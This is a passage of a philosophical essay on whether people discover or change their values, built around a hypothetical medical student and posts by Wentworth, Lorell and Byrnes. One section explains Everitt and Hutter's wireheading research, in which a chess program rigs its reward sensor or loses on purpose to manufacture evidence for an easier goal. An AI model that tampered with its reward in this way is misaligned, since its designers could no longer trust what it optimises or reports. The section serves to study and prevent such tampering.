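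The stakes were small as well. Nielsen and Rehbeck's prizes went up to $30, whereas Allais's argument depended on a sum so large that people might reasonably put great value on having it for certain. Students who accept independence when choosing between small prizes might reject it when the sums are that large. They could also correct a choice with a click, without giving up anything they were attached to, whereas Ana loses several years of work and has to tell her father if she decides that she chose wrongly.

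## Is changing your mind about what you want a discovery?

Suppose Ana leaves medicine at thirty and tells her father, "I thought I wanted to be a surgeon, but I didn't." Wentworth would probably think she had discovered something about her values, but she could mean at least four things.

| What Ana could mean | At twenty | At thirty |
|---|---|---|
| She was wrong about surgery | She valued getting to know patients and thought surgeons did | She has the same values and knows the job better |
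| She was wrong about her values | She believed she valued operating, but she didn't | She has the same values and knows them better |
| Her values changed | She valued operating and knew it | She no longer values it |
| Her values had not yet formed | Nothing in her settled whether she valued operating | She has settled on something else |

The difference matters for what she does next. If she was wrong about surgery, she should look for work that offers what she had hoped to find in surgery, and general practice might suit her well. If she was wrong about her values, she has reason to doubt other beliefs about herself that came from the same source, such as her family. If her values changed, she may have chosen well at twenty. If they had not yet formed then, she would be wasting her time trying to work out what she had really wanted.

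### Learning about surgery

The commenter who thought that tasting ant larvae would teach people about the dish rather than about their values took the same view of disappointments in general. He thought that people who stop finding something valuable have either reassessed it after getting new information or changed how much they value it. He saw no need for a deeper, unobservable value that stayed the same throughout.

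This fits Ana if she expected surgeons to know their patients for years, but it isn't true in general. If two people try the same dish and only one likes it, the difference is in the people, so each has learned something about how they respond to it. Whether they have also learned about their values depends on why they wanted it. If Ana wanted to operate because she expected to enjoy it, and she doesn't, she can still value enjoyment and look for it elsewhere. But if she believed she cared about operating for its own sake, and she feels nothing when she does it well, she has reason to doubt her belief about her values.

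Armstrong's post "Being wrong in ethics" explains how a mistake about the world can make a preference wrong. One of his examples was his own longing for a world where people spontaneously help each other overcome their problems. He noticed he had assumed that this help would get things done as efficiently as markets do. If it wouldn't, the world he longed for would be poorer than the one he pictured. He called the preference wrong in that sense, but he didn't think it was wrong to want people to be helpful. Once he knew about the flaw, he could weigh the lost efficiency against what he liked about that world, and he still mildly preferred it. He thought a preference that survives this correction is no longer wrong.

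Armstrong, who is an atheist, gave the same treatment to a believer who longs to sing God's praises in heaven. He divided this wish into simpler preferences, including ones for humility, for ecstatic feeling and for showing gratitude to God. If there is no God, the first two are unaffected. The gratitude may be an error, or it may be part of a general gratitude towards parents and mentors, in which case the believer has applied a sound preference to the wrong situation. Armstrong thought the believer's main error was overlooking how much they would have to change. Nobody alive would enjoy singing praises for more than a few hours, so God would have to transform the believer's desires, and most of what makes them who they are, including their sense of humour, would stop mattering.

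Ana can divide up her wish to be a surgeon in the same way. Perhaps it combines wishes to heal people, do skilled work with her hands and get to know patients, and only the last depends on a false belief about the job. Armstrong's approach suggests a way to check. If an accurate description of a surgeon's week would have made her drop the plan at twenty and ask which doctors do get to know their patients, she was wrong about surgery. If she would have kept the plan anyway, the error probably didn't matter much. The check also works in reverse. If she was wrong about surgery, then at thirty she should want a post at a hospital where surgeons follow their patients for years.

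### Did she stop valuing it, or never start?

A reader put to Wentworth the simpler view that people have definite values at any given time and that experience changes them. Wentworth replied that, under his model of how the brain learns from reward, what the reader called values are only people's current estimates of their values. These estimates should change the way beliefs do, so he predicted that people more often discover they never valued something than stop valuing it. He did not deny that values themselves sometimes change.

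A post that Wentworth co-wrote cites the way people talk as evidence for this. When adults are embarrassed that they once believed they had found the highest aim of human existence, they seem to be describing a belief they used to hold. But a commenter pointed out that people also talk about things that once mattered most to them and no longer do, without claiming to have been mistaken. The commenter who discussed ant larvae thought the embarrassed adult had matured, and compared the change to wine in a barrel, which is not becoming what it always was. Ordinary speech can describe both kinds of change, but it doesn't show which is more common.

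Asking people directly wouldn't show it either. As Wentworth noted, most people don't keep track of the difference, and they may have motives for choosing one description. The same commenter thought people have a persistent illusion that they have always been as they are today. If he is right, many people whose values have changed will report a discovery. Suppose 100 people give up a career, of whom 30 had misjudged their values and 70 had changed them. If all of the 30 and half of the 70 say they never really wanted it, a survey will record 65 discoveries instead of 30. People can also misreport in the other direction out of kindness, since it is easier to tell a former partner "I stopped loving you" than "I never loved you".

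Records from the time would be better evidence. Medical students who all say they want to be surgeons could keep diaries from their first term, noting what they read by choice and how they feel in the operating theatre. Ten years later, researchers could compare the diaries of those who became surgeons with those of the students who left. If the leavers had been wrong about their values, their diaries should differ from the others from the start. If their values changed, the two sets should look alike at first and differ later, perhaps after a year of exhaustion or the birth of a child. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a student who did value surgery, but only a little, might also write about it with less enthusiasm from the start and be more likely to lose interest.

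Being able to predict a change in what someone wants doesn't show that the change is a discovery. Another commenter suggested that people have no value specific to ant larvae before tasting them, but that some people would reliably come to like them in most normal circumstances. That may be true, and it may be all some people mean when they say they would discover a liking. But parents can also predict that a six-year-old will lose interest in dinosaurs, and they don't conclude that the child doesn't care about them now.

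### The child and the sweets

A child loves sweets, eats as many as possible, feels sick, and afterwards wants fewer. Steven Byrnes and a commenter disagreed about this case in the comments on his post *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, which is about AI systems that would learn roughly as the brain does.

Byrnes thought the child's values had changed. The idea of eating lots of sweets appealed to the child because their brain had responded to sweets as something good. Then the child felt sick, the brain responded to that as something bad, and the idea lost its appeal. On this account, the child was not wrong about what they wanted, either before or after feeling sick.

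The commenter thought the taste for sweets had served the child's health all along, although the child was not wise enough to know it. Byrnes took this to mean that the child had misunderstood their own preferences and then corrected the mistake. The commenter didn't quite accept that summary, and preferred "ill-considered" to "wrong". He agreed with Byrnes about what happens in the brain and denied that their two accounts conflicted.

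Their disagreement depends on what it means to want something for its own sake. The commenter distinguished two senses, one in which the person is unaware of any further purpose and one in which there is no further purpose whose discovery would change the desire. Children want sweets for their own sake in the first sense, and people can easily know when they have no further purpose in mind. To know that the second sense applies, they would have to treat their failure to imagine anything that would change their mind as proof that nothing could.

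This is a good reason for Ana to be less sure of what she values for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the child valued health. Health may explain why children's tastes adjust after they feel sick, but a child need not care about the purpose a taste serves. Otherwise, by similar reasoning, everyone who falls in love would value having descendants. A pill that prevented the nausea without making the sweets healthier would help to show whether the child valued health or only feeling well. A child who took it and went on eating happily, even after learning about the harm, would seem to have cared only about feeling well.

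Byrnes and the commenter also discussed bodybuilders who inject oil to make their arms look bigger. Byrnes said that if a man wants giant, weird-looking arms, his preference may be unwise but it isn't mistaken. The commenter said that men who do this always put the bulges where admired muscles would be, which suggests that they want to look strong. This is the right kind of evidence for an error about one's values, because a pattern across many choices can point to an aim that people might not report.

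His other example was someone who buys a burrito, enjoys it, and spends the next four hours in the bathroom. He compared this to buying something because of a false advertisement, since the buyer's mental picture of the burrito left out the consequences. But then the buyer was mistaken about the burrito, just as the child's clearest mistake was not knowing that eating so many sweets would make them sick. Neither case gives much support to Wentworth's claim that people typically find out they were wrong about their values.

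### Wants that are still taking shape

The reader who told Wentworth that metapreferences get too little attention also disputed his evidence. People sometimes say they thought they wanted something but in hindsight didn't. The reader suspected that often, and perhaps almost always, these people hadn't yet "computed / decided" at the time whether they wanted it.

Computing an answer is different from deciding on one. Someone who has never multiplied 53 by 59 may not know the answer, but it is already 3,127 before they work it out. If Ana's wants are like that, she could have been wrong about them at twenty, and the reader's view is close to Wentworth's. If she had to decide what she wanted, there was no earlier answer for her to get wrong.

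The reader's examples, friendship and love, support the view that we decide what we want rather than discover it. At first Ana may feel only that something about a new acquaintance makes her want to keep seeing them. The reader thought some of this vagueness is confusion that could be cleared up, but probably not all of it, because friends create something together that neither could have specified in advance. What Ana comes to value in the friendship will depend partly on what her friend says and does, so nothing in her on the day they met could have determined it.

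The reader called such values "proleptic", meaning that people have them in a foreshadowed form. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) uses the word more exactly in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*. She says proleptic reasons have two faces. One appeals to the person as they are now, and only the person they are trying to become can fully see the other. *Proleptic Reasons*, in which she introduces the idea, gives the example of learning to appreciate classical music. A beginner might go to concerts partly because she likes the friend who invites her, and partly because she believes the music has something she can't yet hear properly and wants to get better at hearing it.

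Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes it from self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have, and from changes in value that merely happen to a person. Someone who joins a gym because they value health, and hopes to start liking exercise, is cultivating themselves. The beginner at the concert is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet have.

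She also argues that endorsement can't produce a new value, though she thinks accounts like Frankfurt's and Watson's need it to. Suppose Ana, a feminist, concludes that she ought to care about a campaign she is indifferent to. She has changed her mind about what she ought to value, but she may still be indifferent to the campaign. Coming to care about it takes further work, and Callard thinks that work raises a puzzle. If the new value follows from Ana's old ones, she is only working out the implications of what she already valued. If it has no connection with them, it seems to be something that happened to her.

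Callard answers that the later self provides the standard. Ana's first attempts to care about surgery succeed to the extent that she comes to see in it what a surgeon who loves the work sees. Only her present desires and beliefs cause these attempts. The surgeon she hopes to be is just the standard for judging them, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. A reviewer of the book agreed that people try to acquire new values but doubted that this raises any distinctive puzzle. On this view, Ana may need only the ordinary reason that people she trusts find surgery absorbing.

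Even if the reviewer is right, aspiration is a state that Wentworth's contrast between true and false estimates leaves out. At twenty, Ana might have partly valued surgery, known that she understood it poorly, and been trying to understand it better. If she later left surgery, she would have abandoned that attempt or failed at it, and she would not need to say that she had been wrong about herself.

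However, people's later accounts are poor evidence of what they valued earlier. Ana might see early signs of her calling in her clumsy first stitches if she became a surgeon, or in her talks with patients on the ward if she became a family doctor. Evidence that small accidents could have sent her either way would be more informative. If a medical school assigned first placements by lot, and students tended to end up devoted to whichever specialty they had met first, that would suggest that many of them had no settled value when they arrived. But a placement could also have changed a value they already had or taught them what a specialty is like.

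### Making up one's mind or finding out

Whether Ana could have been wrong at twenty also depends on how people know what they want. Philosophers disagree about this, and some of their accounts imply that people can hardly ever be wrong about it.

Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people ordinarily know their attitudes by making up their minds. Krista Lawlor, who criticizes this view in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), explains it with the example of people who wonder whether they fear unemployment. They ask themselves whether unemployment is something to be feared and weigh the reasons, and their conclusion is their fear or lack of it. On this view, when Ana asks whether she wants to be a surgeon, she considers whether being one is worth wanting. If she concludes that it is, she wants it, and she knows this because she has just made up her mind.

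On this view, Ana can fail to reach a conclusion, but ordinarily she can't reach one and later discover that she had been wrong about what she wanted. At thirty she has changed her mind. Moran allowed that people can have desires they see no reason for. A therapist might convince someone that they want revenge. But he thought that knowing about a desire in this way leaves people estranged from it, as if it belonged to somebody else, and he did not count it as ordinary self-knowledge.

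Lawlor objects that Moran has merged two questions, what to want and what one wants. Her example is Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her head. Katherine could decide that a second child would be good for the family and still not know whether she wants one. In another philosopher's example, people judge that exercise is valuable but know that they don't want to do any.

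Katherine finds out whether she wants another child by paying attention to what goes through her mind. Putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance turns out to be pregnant. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, and waits to see whether she accepts the idea or resists it. She may then notice that she always imagines a child exactly like the one she has, and begin to suspect that what she wants is to have him all over again. Lawlor calls this an inference because Katherine is looking for the desire that best explains her thoughts and feelings, and like other inferences, it can be wrong.

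Katherine can't be certain that she has got it right. Lawlor mentions two signs that she has. The desire would explain what she has been imagining, and once she acknowledges it, she begins to feel hope and to wonder how they might manage. Feeling at ease with the answer isn't enough, since some people who can't bear not knowing cling to the first answer they think of. Ana's early certainty about surgery could have been like that. If she had examined her daydreams at twenty, she might have noticed that they were all about telling her father she had qualified, and never about operating.

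Lawlor's account allows for the kind of mistake that Wentworth needs, but it doesn't show that a desire was always there to find. She admits that someone could say Katherine doesn't have the desire for a second child until she knows she has it. She answers that this doesn't match the experience of searching, in which people often feel there is a fact to discover, but that feeling could be mistaken. The change in Katherine's thoughts could mean that she has identified a desire she already had, or that calling it a desire helped to make it one. Charles Taylor, another philosopher Lawlor discusses, thinks that people's interpretations partly shape their emotions, though they can't create an emotion just by naming it. Lawlor is also writing about desires in general, and Katherine could be right that she wants a second child without valuing it in the sense that matters to Wentworth.

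Quassim Cassam defends a similar view in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). He thinks people can infer their attitudes from a wide range of evidence, including their behaviour, inner speech, dreams and passing feelings. He compares this to knowing from droppings and buckets of half-eaten feed that a pig is nearby, without seeing it. The evidence needn't be conclusive, and people needn't notice themselves making the inference. On this view, Ana's evenings in front of the television and her boredom with anatomy would both count as evidence, and both could mislead her.

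In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus describes a hungry diner who finds everything on the menu tempting and cares only about having a delicious meal. Because the diner might regret their order, they can be wrong about what they want, and they can also know it. Marcus limits this claim to wants connected with the prospect of pleasure, which may not include Ana's wish to be a surgeon.

Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn other general facts. Pleasure and displeasure serve as something like observations. If Ana is interested whenever she talks to patients and bored whenever she operates, she can conclude that talking to patients is worth more of her time than operating. She could go wrong by generalizing from too few cases, for example by judging all of surgery from one badly run hospital. But Millgram's theory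 is about what is worth pursuing, so her mistake need not be about a value she already had. Trying things can also change what people value, so a changed reaction doesn't show that the earlier one was an error.

Callard's beginner raises a further problem for learning by trial. Someone who judged classical music by her first three concerts might give it up just before she learned to appreciate it. A first-year student can learn very little from a few dull mornings in the operating theatre about whether she could come to value surgery. Ana can learn more from such mornings after several years, provided that the operating itself bored her and not the hospital.

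## Could a person's values be something inferred from feelings of reward?

If Ana is bored whenever she operates, Wentworth would take her boredom as evidence about her values. He and his collaborator David Lorell set out this idea in the post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* in September 2024, four months before his comment on metapreferences. His answer to the question of ground truth also starts from this idea.

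The post begins with two puzzles. The first is where evidence about values comes from. People seem to learn about their own values much as they learn about anything else, but facts about the outside world don't seem to show what anyone should care about. The second is how values relate to reward signals, the brain's responses that mark an experience or thought as good or bad and that it learns from. These signals influence what people come to care about, but they can't simply be values, since a pang of disgust lasts seconds and a value can last for decades.

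Wentworth and Lorell proposed a single answer to both puzzles, which is that rewards are the evidence from which people learn about their values. On this account, the brain treats a reward as partly caused by how much the person values something. It then revises its estimate of that value as it would any other belief.

Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their values in the way an astronomer learns about a planet by correcting an estimate of its distance. This differs from the simplest kind of learning from reward, in which a rat presses a lever more often after getting food. The rat's behaviour has changed, but it may have no beliefs about what it values.

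### A chess program that rigs its own score

Wentworth and Lorell credit an earlier version of the model to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who were trying to solve a problem called wireheading. Programmers can train a chess program by giving it a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But a clever enough program might find it easier to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward than to win, so that the sensor always reads 1.

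Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the program should treat its reward as evidence instead of as its goal. Its goal would be to satisfy a "true utility function", which gives every state of the world a score for how good it is. The program doesn't know this function, so it considers several candidates and revises their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

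C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) ÷ C(r | s)

Here u is a candidate function, s is the state of the world and r is the reward. C(u) is the probability the program gave u beforehand. C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the score r, and 0 otherwise. C(r | s) is the total probability of the reward across all candidates. Each reward therefore rules out the candidates that don't fit it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

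This is not enough to prevent tampering. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, the program assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being bad (−1) and one-third to losing being good (1), while a neutral position scores 0 either way. The program could lose on purpose and set the sensor to report 1, which would manufacture evidence for a goal that is easier to achieve. Only the candidate that rates losing as good fits that report, so the program can expect to become certain that losing is good, and it gives this plan a score of 1.

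Everitt and Hutter's remedy was to forbid any action that the program could expect to shift its beliefs about the true function in a particular direction. By their analogy, people should conclude that there is milk from seeing it in the fridge, but not from deciding to look. Under this restriction, the program has to judge a loss by its present beliefs, which give the loss an expected score of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-seeking program always chose to rig its sensor. Under most settings, the restricted program considered only states in which the sensor was not rigged.

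Wentworth and Lorell say that having beliefs about their own values lets people avoid wireheading. But Everitt and Hutter proved that a program with such beliefs and no further restriction values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does, so people must have something more. Knowing how rewards go wrong might be enough, since someone who knows that heroin is pleasant whatever a person values has no reason to take the pleasure as evidence about their values. Everitt and Hutter thought building such knowledge into a program would probably solve the problem, but feared that designers would find it too hard to specify.

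The human case also differs from the chess program's because no outside judge hands out Ana's feelings. The program's judge knows which positions count as wins, so the program's beliefs about the true function are right or wrong. Wentworth and Lorell kept the idea that people infer their values from reward, but they still had to explain what a person would be inferring.

### Disgust at ant larvae

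Their main example is a first taste of escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner enjoys it and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae. The diner pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers the estimate of how good escamoles are. Another person says that escamoles are very healthy. This produces no particular feeling, but the diner already values health, so the estimate rises to the extent that the diner believes the claim.

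Finally, the diner considers what caused the disgust. It could be that they don't value the dish, or that they have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouth. The diner knows they have the aversion, so the disgust is weaker evidence about their values than it first seemed. They partly reverse the earlier reduction, and may eat the larvae while still feeling some disgust.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Lorell illustrated it with a pavement that could be wet because of rain or because of a sprinkler that comes on at random. Seeing that the pavement is wet makes both more probable. Learning that the sprinkler was on then makes rain less probable, because the sprinkler is enough to account for the water.

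In the larvae example, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the diner really dislikes the dish and a 0.5 chance that they have the inborn aversion (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that the two are independent, that either is enough to cause disgust, and that nothing else causes it.

| | Inborn aversion | No inborn aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Real dislike | 0.15 (disgust) | 0.15 (disgust) |
| No real dislike | 0.35 (disgust) | 0.35 (no disgust) |

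The three cases with disgust add up to 0.65, of which 0.30 comes from cases with real dislike. Once the diner feels disgust, the chance of real dislike is 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46. If the diner then learns that they have the aversion, only the left-hand column still applies, and the chance falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.30, the same as before they felt disgust.

The diner in the post only partly reverses the reduction, which would be right if the aversion didn't always cause disgust. If it caused disgust four times out of five when there was no real dislike, the chance of real dislike would fall to about 0.35 instead of 0.30. In either case, the diner has lost most of a reason to think they don't like larvae, but hasn't found a reason to think they do.

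The diner knew about the aversion all along, and so shouldn't have lowered the estimate so far to begin with. Wentworth and Lorell's explanation for the mistake is that the calculation takes effort, and reflection gives the brain time to do it. That seems true to life, since people often know they are tired or hungry and still take an hour to realise that this is why everything seems hopeless.

Ana can treat her dread of anatomy in the same way. If the smell of the dissecting room makes her feel sick whatever she does there, her dread is weak evidence about surgery. The same applies to pleasant feelings. If she feels proud when she tells people she is going to be a surgeon, but would feel just as proud of any career that pleased her father, her pride is weak evidence too.

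Someone has to decide that the aversion is not itself one of the diner's values before the calculation can begin. A reader asked how people could know this about their inborn reactions. Wentworth said he did not yet understand when people treat such a reaction as separate from what they value, and critics doubt that the distinction is more than a judgement call.

### An apple on a screen

Wentworth and Lorell answer the question of ground truth in a sequel from October 2024, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They hold that a person has values exactly to the extent that a consistent set of values gives a compact account of the person's rewards. Suppose Ana records a hundred pleasant and unpleasant moments from her training. If the rule "pleasant when she is talking to a patient, unpleasant when she isn't" fits ninety of them, she could replace the list with the rule and ten exceptions.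 Her values would be whatever the best rule of this kind describes. Her belief that she values operating is false if that rule gives operating little or no weight.

If no rule is much shorter than the full list, she has nothing to be right or wrong about. Wentworth and Lorell accept this and say a sceptic about values would then be "entirely correct". Whether people's rewards fit a short rule is a factual question, and the sequel offers no evidence on it.

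Wentworth and Lorell compared values to an apple in a computer-generated video. There is no real apple, but viewers can still predict that a spot on it will be there in the next shot, and can notice a scratch they had missed. People can know things about Harry Potter in the same way, although he exists only in books and films. On this view, people learn about their values from rewards, as viewers learn about the apple from the screen. Wentworth and Lorell had first described values as a structure inside the mind. By January 2025, Wentworth thought that the mind contains only an estimate of a person's values, and that it projects the true values, if there are any, onto the world.

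The comparison also gives a way to tell a change in values from the correction of a mistake about them. If the screen shows one apple early on and a different one later, the apple has changed. But when viewers notice a scratch and then find it in the earlier shots too, only their beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell's examples of real change are ageing and pregnancy, which alter the body's rewards for a long time. Their example of a mistake is a man who believes he values power even if gaining it does others some harm. When he gets the chance to gain it that way, he feels far more squeamish than he expected, and realises he would have felt the same at any earlier time.

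A commenter asked about rats that normally dislike very salty water but enjoy it when their bodies lack salt. The commenter thought the rats had valued a healthy balance of salt all along, even though their rewards reversed. Under Wentworth and Lorell's test, the commenter is right if one rule about balance describes the rewards more compactly than two rules about salt, and the rats' values have changed if it doesn't.

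This test would help show whether Ana discovered something about herself at thirty or changed. If operating thrilled her at twenty and bores her now, two sets of values fit her feelings better than one, so she changed. If it never gave her much pleasure, she was wrong about herself. But the man who valued power had never had the chance to feel squeamish, so the claim that he was mistaken depends on rewards he would have had. Similarly, if Ana had not yet operated at twenty, what she valued then depends on how operating would have felt, and her boredom ten years later is uncertain evidence of that.

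The test also applies to values Ana may have picked up from her family. One commenter described a child whose playmates prize hard work and who grows up feeling good about doing his duty. With different parents, he might have come to feel that way about solving puzzles. In late 2025 Wentworth wrote that something is a true part of a person's values once it produces the right feelings by itself, even if other people's messages put it there. He contrasted this with people who tell themselves they value something without having the feelings. So Ana does value operating if years of family talk have taught her to love it, but not if they have taught her only to say she does.

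### Temperature and leftover uncertainty

Wentworth also used a comparison from physics to explain how a quantity could be useful without being fully there to observe. In a simple model of a gas, temperature is a latent variable, meaning that people infer it from other observations and never observe it directly. The particles' velocities are spread around zero, and the spread is wider when the temperature is higher. Someone who knew every velocity could estimate the temperature very closely, but slightly different temperatures could have produced the same velocities. No further observation could remove this small uncertainty, because the model contains nothing but the particles.

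Wentworth thinks values are like this, so even complete knowledge of Ana's rewards might not determine exactly how much she values surgery. Her estimate can still be wrong, just as it would be wrong to think a hot oven is freezing despite the uncertainty about the gas. He can still say that people are badly wrong about their values if the remaining uncertainty is small.

The error is small for a gas because a gas has so many particles. With only a hundred, an estimate of the temperature would typically be off by about 8 per cent, while with the number in a litre of air the error would be negligible. Nobody knows which case a person's rewards resemble. Ana has had many feelings, but perhaps only a few dozen that bear on operating, and some of them conflict. Wentworth accepted that two people with much the same rewards could reach different estimates because their brains started from different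 assumptions, and that no further evidence would decide between them. If this happens often, many of the conflicts he attributes to wrong estimates would involve no error that anyone could identify.

One commenter thought the word "real" in the sequel's title was too strong, because it suggests that complete knowledge of the physical world would settle what a person values, while the argument shows only that the idea of values helps to predict what the person will feel. Wentworth replied that many useful quantities are like this, and that anyone can treat them as facts about a fictional world, as with Harry Potter. That defends his use of the idea, but it doesn't give Ana any more reason to follow the fiction when she chooses a career.

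### People who edit their own rewards

Another commenter imagined a person who loses all feelings of reward and receives a device for programming new ones. The person would probably try to restore the old feelings, such as excitement at solving a problem. The person's values would then determine the rewards, which suggests that values are more than a pattern in the rewards.

The reply compared this to a messaging app that stores its users' messages in a database and keeps temporary copies elsewhere for speed. If something wiped the database, the owner would rebuild it from the copies, but the database would still be the "source of ground truth" in normal use. Similarly, a person could use remembered value estimates to restore the rewards if they were lost, although the rewards normally determine whether the estimates are right. A mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no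 reason to program one set of rewards over another.

This is a fair answer about emergencies, but people influence their own rewards all the time, as the commenter noted. Ana might join a study group to make anatomy more fun because she believes that she values surgery. If it works, her later enjoyment is only weak evidence for that belief, because the belief helped produce it. She would be a little like the chess program that manufactured evidence for an easier goal, except that she would be making a hard goal more pleasant and wouldn't want to deceive herself. Everitt and Hutter's program could avoid this problem by refusing such actions, but a person who refused them would never try to acquire a taste for anything.

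### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes agreed that people's desires shift as they learn and think, but he objected to describing this as learning *about* their values. Learning about something implies that there is a fact about it and that the learner's beliefs are getting closer to that fact. Byrnes doesn't think people's desires converge on anything like that. Ana might want surgery at twenty, general practice at thirty and a vineyard at forty, with good reasons each time, and be no closer to a final answer.

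Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had claimed only that the brain works *as though* there were values to learn about. They imagined a reasoner programmed to believe it lives in the Game of Life, a simple computer world of cells that switch on and off. If its only input came from a webcam in a flat, it would keep trying to work out where the patterns of cells were, though there were none. The day after publishing the post, they added a section that clarified this and left open whether any real values exist.

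The reply weakens the claim that people often get their values wrong. The reasoner's beliefs about the webcam are not even rough estimates of anything, and if people's beliefs about their values were like that, hindsight would only replace one baseless belief with another. That claim therefore depends on the sequel's further claim that rewards fit a compact rule. Even if they do, Byrnes's objection partly holds, because the rule that best fits Ana's feelings up to age thirty may not be the one that best fits them up to forty. Under the sequel's test, this could mean that her values keep changing.

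Byrnes's other objection was about action. Any account of the mind needs some part that makes a person do something by scoring it highly. Wentworth proposed at the time that this part was the person's values, which he treated as a latent variable in the brain's model of the world. Byrnes asked how the brain would pick out that variable from all the others and connect it to action. He also asked what would happen in a brain whose model of the world had no such variable. He thinks fish and very young children probably have no picture of their own motives, yet they still act.

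Byrnes himself thinks that the model of the world is in the cortex, while the part that drives action is in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. An adult's model of the world can include a picture of what drives them, just as it includes a picture of their arm, but in both cases the picture is separate from the thing it represents.

In October 2024, Wentworth and Lorell described people as choosing whatever scores highest on their estimates of their own values, after allowing for uncertainty. Byrnes's example of the lie-in led Wentworth to give up that view, at least tentatively. He still thought that the brain models its values, and guessed that much of the structure for doing so is inborn, but said he did not know the details.

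Byrnes's picture of the arm allows for a different kind of mistake. Ana could believe that she is keen on surgery when the part of her brain that drives action does not motivate her towards it, and her belief would be false as a matter of ordinary biology. But she would be wrong about her present motivation, which would include any pull towards the television and would change whenever her rewards did. Neither Byrnes nor Wentworth would call this motivation her values.

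In November 2025, Wentworth wrote in *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug* that Byrnes had made "pretty compelling" arguments that Wentworth's account wasn't fully right yet. He now used "human values" as a placeholder for something he hoped to define once he understood more about how minds work. He distinguished it from preferences, goals, moral principles and emotions.

In another post that month he offered a practical test, which is to imagine different things and notice which ones feel "yummy" or fill you with longing. His own list included a great night of dancing and a good mathematical theory of how minds work. He contrasted these feelings with what parents, teachers and books have taught people they ought to value. Ana could try this by imagining an ordinary Tuesday in an operating theatre and then the party when she qualifies.

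The test is easier to use than the reward model, but it leaves out the model's best feature, explaining away. A commenter pointed out that a heroin addict may long for heroin more than for anything else, so the test would count heroin as his main value. Another noticed that a new relationship feels more exciting than a ten-year one, even to someone who values the old one far more. Explaining away could deal with both cases by attributing the addict's longing to the drug and the excitement to novelty, but anyone who uses the test has to add that step.

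### From what Ana values to what she should do

The title of the September post claims that reward bridges the is-ought gap. This gap is the difficulty, which David Hume pointed out, of getting from statements about how things are to conclusions about how they ought to be. If the claim were right, Ana could learn what she ought to do by studying her feelings.

Suppose Ana's feelings show beyond doubt that she values talking to patients but not operating. That is a fact about her, just as being left-handed is. To conclude that she ought to leave surgery, she needs a further premise, such as that people ought to do what serves their values. Her feelings of reward are not evidence for that premise, so they don't get her from an "is" to an "ought".

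Many people will readily accept that, in a case like Ana's, a person's values affect what she has reason to do. The philosopher Kirwin discusses the widely accepted idea that some of a person's reasons depend on what that person wants, likes or cares about. Someone who likes dancing has a reason to go to a party that someone else may lack, and people choose an ice cream because it is their favourite flavour, not because the flavour is valuable in itself. If some reasons are like this, evidence about Ana's values is also evidence about what she has reason to do. But that idea links her values to her reasons however she learned about her values, even if she learned about them from a horoscope that happened to be right.

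The premise is much harder to accept in other cases. A commenter imagined a sadist who greatly enjoys torturing animals and whose parents taught him that this is wrong. Under the reward model, he can ask whether the pleasure comes from an inborn quirk or from actually valuing the animals' pain. If he finds that he does value it, he has learned something true about himself, but it would be absurd to conclude that he ought to torture more animals.

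Wentworth and Lorell may have meant something more modest. A reader summarized their view as saying that people experience rewards and that values "encode the way things ought to be", and they called the summary basically accurate. On this reading, the "ought" is part of the content of a person's values. Ana's feelings are evidence of how she would like the world to be, and whether she is right to like it that way is a separate question. This solves the puzzle they began with, about how anyone could get evidence about their own values, but it doesn't address Hume's problem.

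### What would test the model

Wentworth said that the reward model can in principle be tested. He and Lorell also said that if people learn about their values the way they learn about other things, their reasoning about values should show explaining away and the other patterns of ordinary reasoning.

Researchers could look for explaining away by giving volunteers an unfamiliar food and a capsule that makes everyone feel sick. They could tell one group about the capsule before the meal, another group afterwards, and a third group nothing. If people treat their nausea as evidence, the two informed groups should end up with about the same opinion of the food, since the order of the evidence doesn't matter to a careful reasoner. The third group should think worse of it. If rewards just strengthen or weaken desires, the nausea should put people off the food in all three groups, and a later explanation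 should do little to change that.

Everyday experience suggests a mixed result. Many people come to dislike a food they ate just before a stomach bug, even when they know the food wasn't to blame. Wentworth and Lorell allow for disgust that persists after a person has explained it away, so the researchers would have to ask both what people believe about the food and whether they are willing to eat it. A positive result would not settle the dispute with Byrnes, because he accepts that people reason about their feelings in this way.

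A test between the two views would have to check for convergence. The imaginary medical school that assigns first placements by lot could rotate all its students through every specialty and ask them each year what they value in their work. Suppose the lottery made a large difference to their answers in the first year and almost none in the fifth, while the students still differed from one another in stable ways. That would suggest that each student had been finding out what she valued. If the effect of the lottery lasted or grew, that would favor Byrnes's view that desires shift without converging. That result would not be decisive, though, because a first placement might permanently change what a student finds rewarding, and then her values really would depend on the lottery.

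The sequel's own claim that rewards fit a compact rule needs the most direct test. Researchers could spend a year recording what students find rewarding, find the set of values that best fits the record, and see whether it predicts the next year's rewards better than assuming that each activity will feel as it did last time. They would have to decide what counts as a reward, because Wentworth and Lorell write of a single stream of reward without choosing between Berridge's "wanting" and "liking". Ana's evenings of television might count as hundreds of rewards if the researchers measured "wanting", but hardly any if they measured "liking".

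## What standard beyond present wants could make a person wrong?

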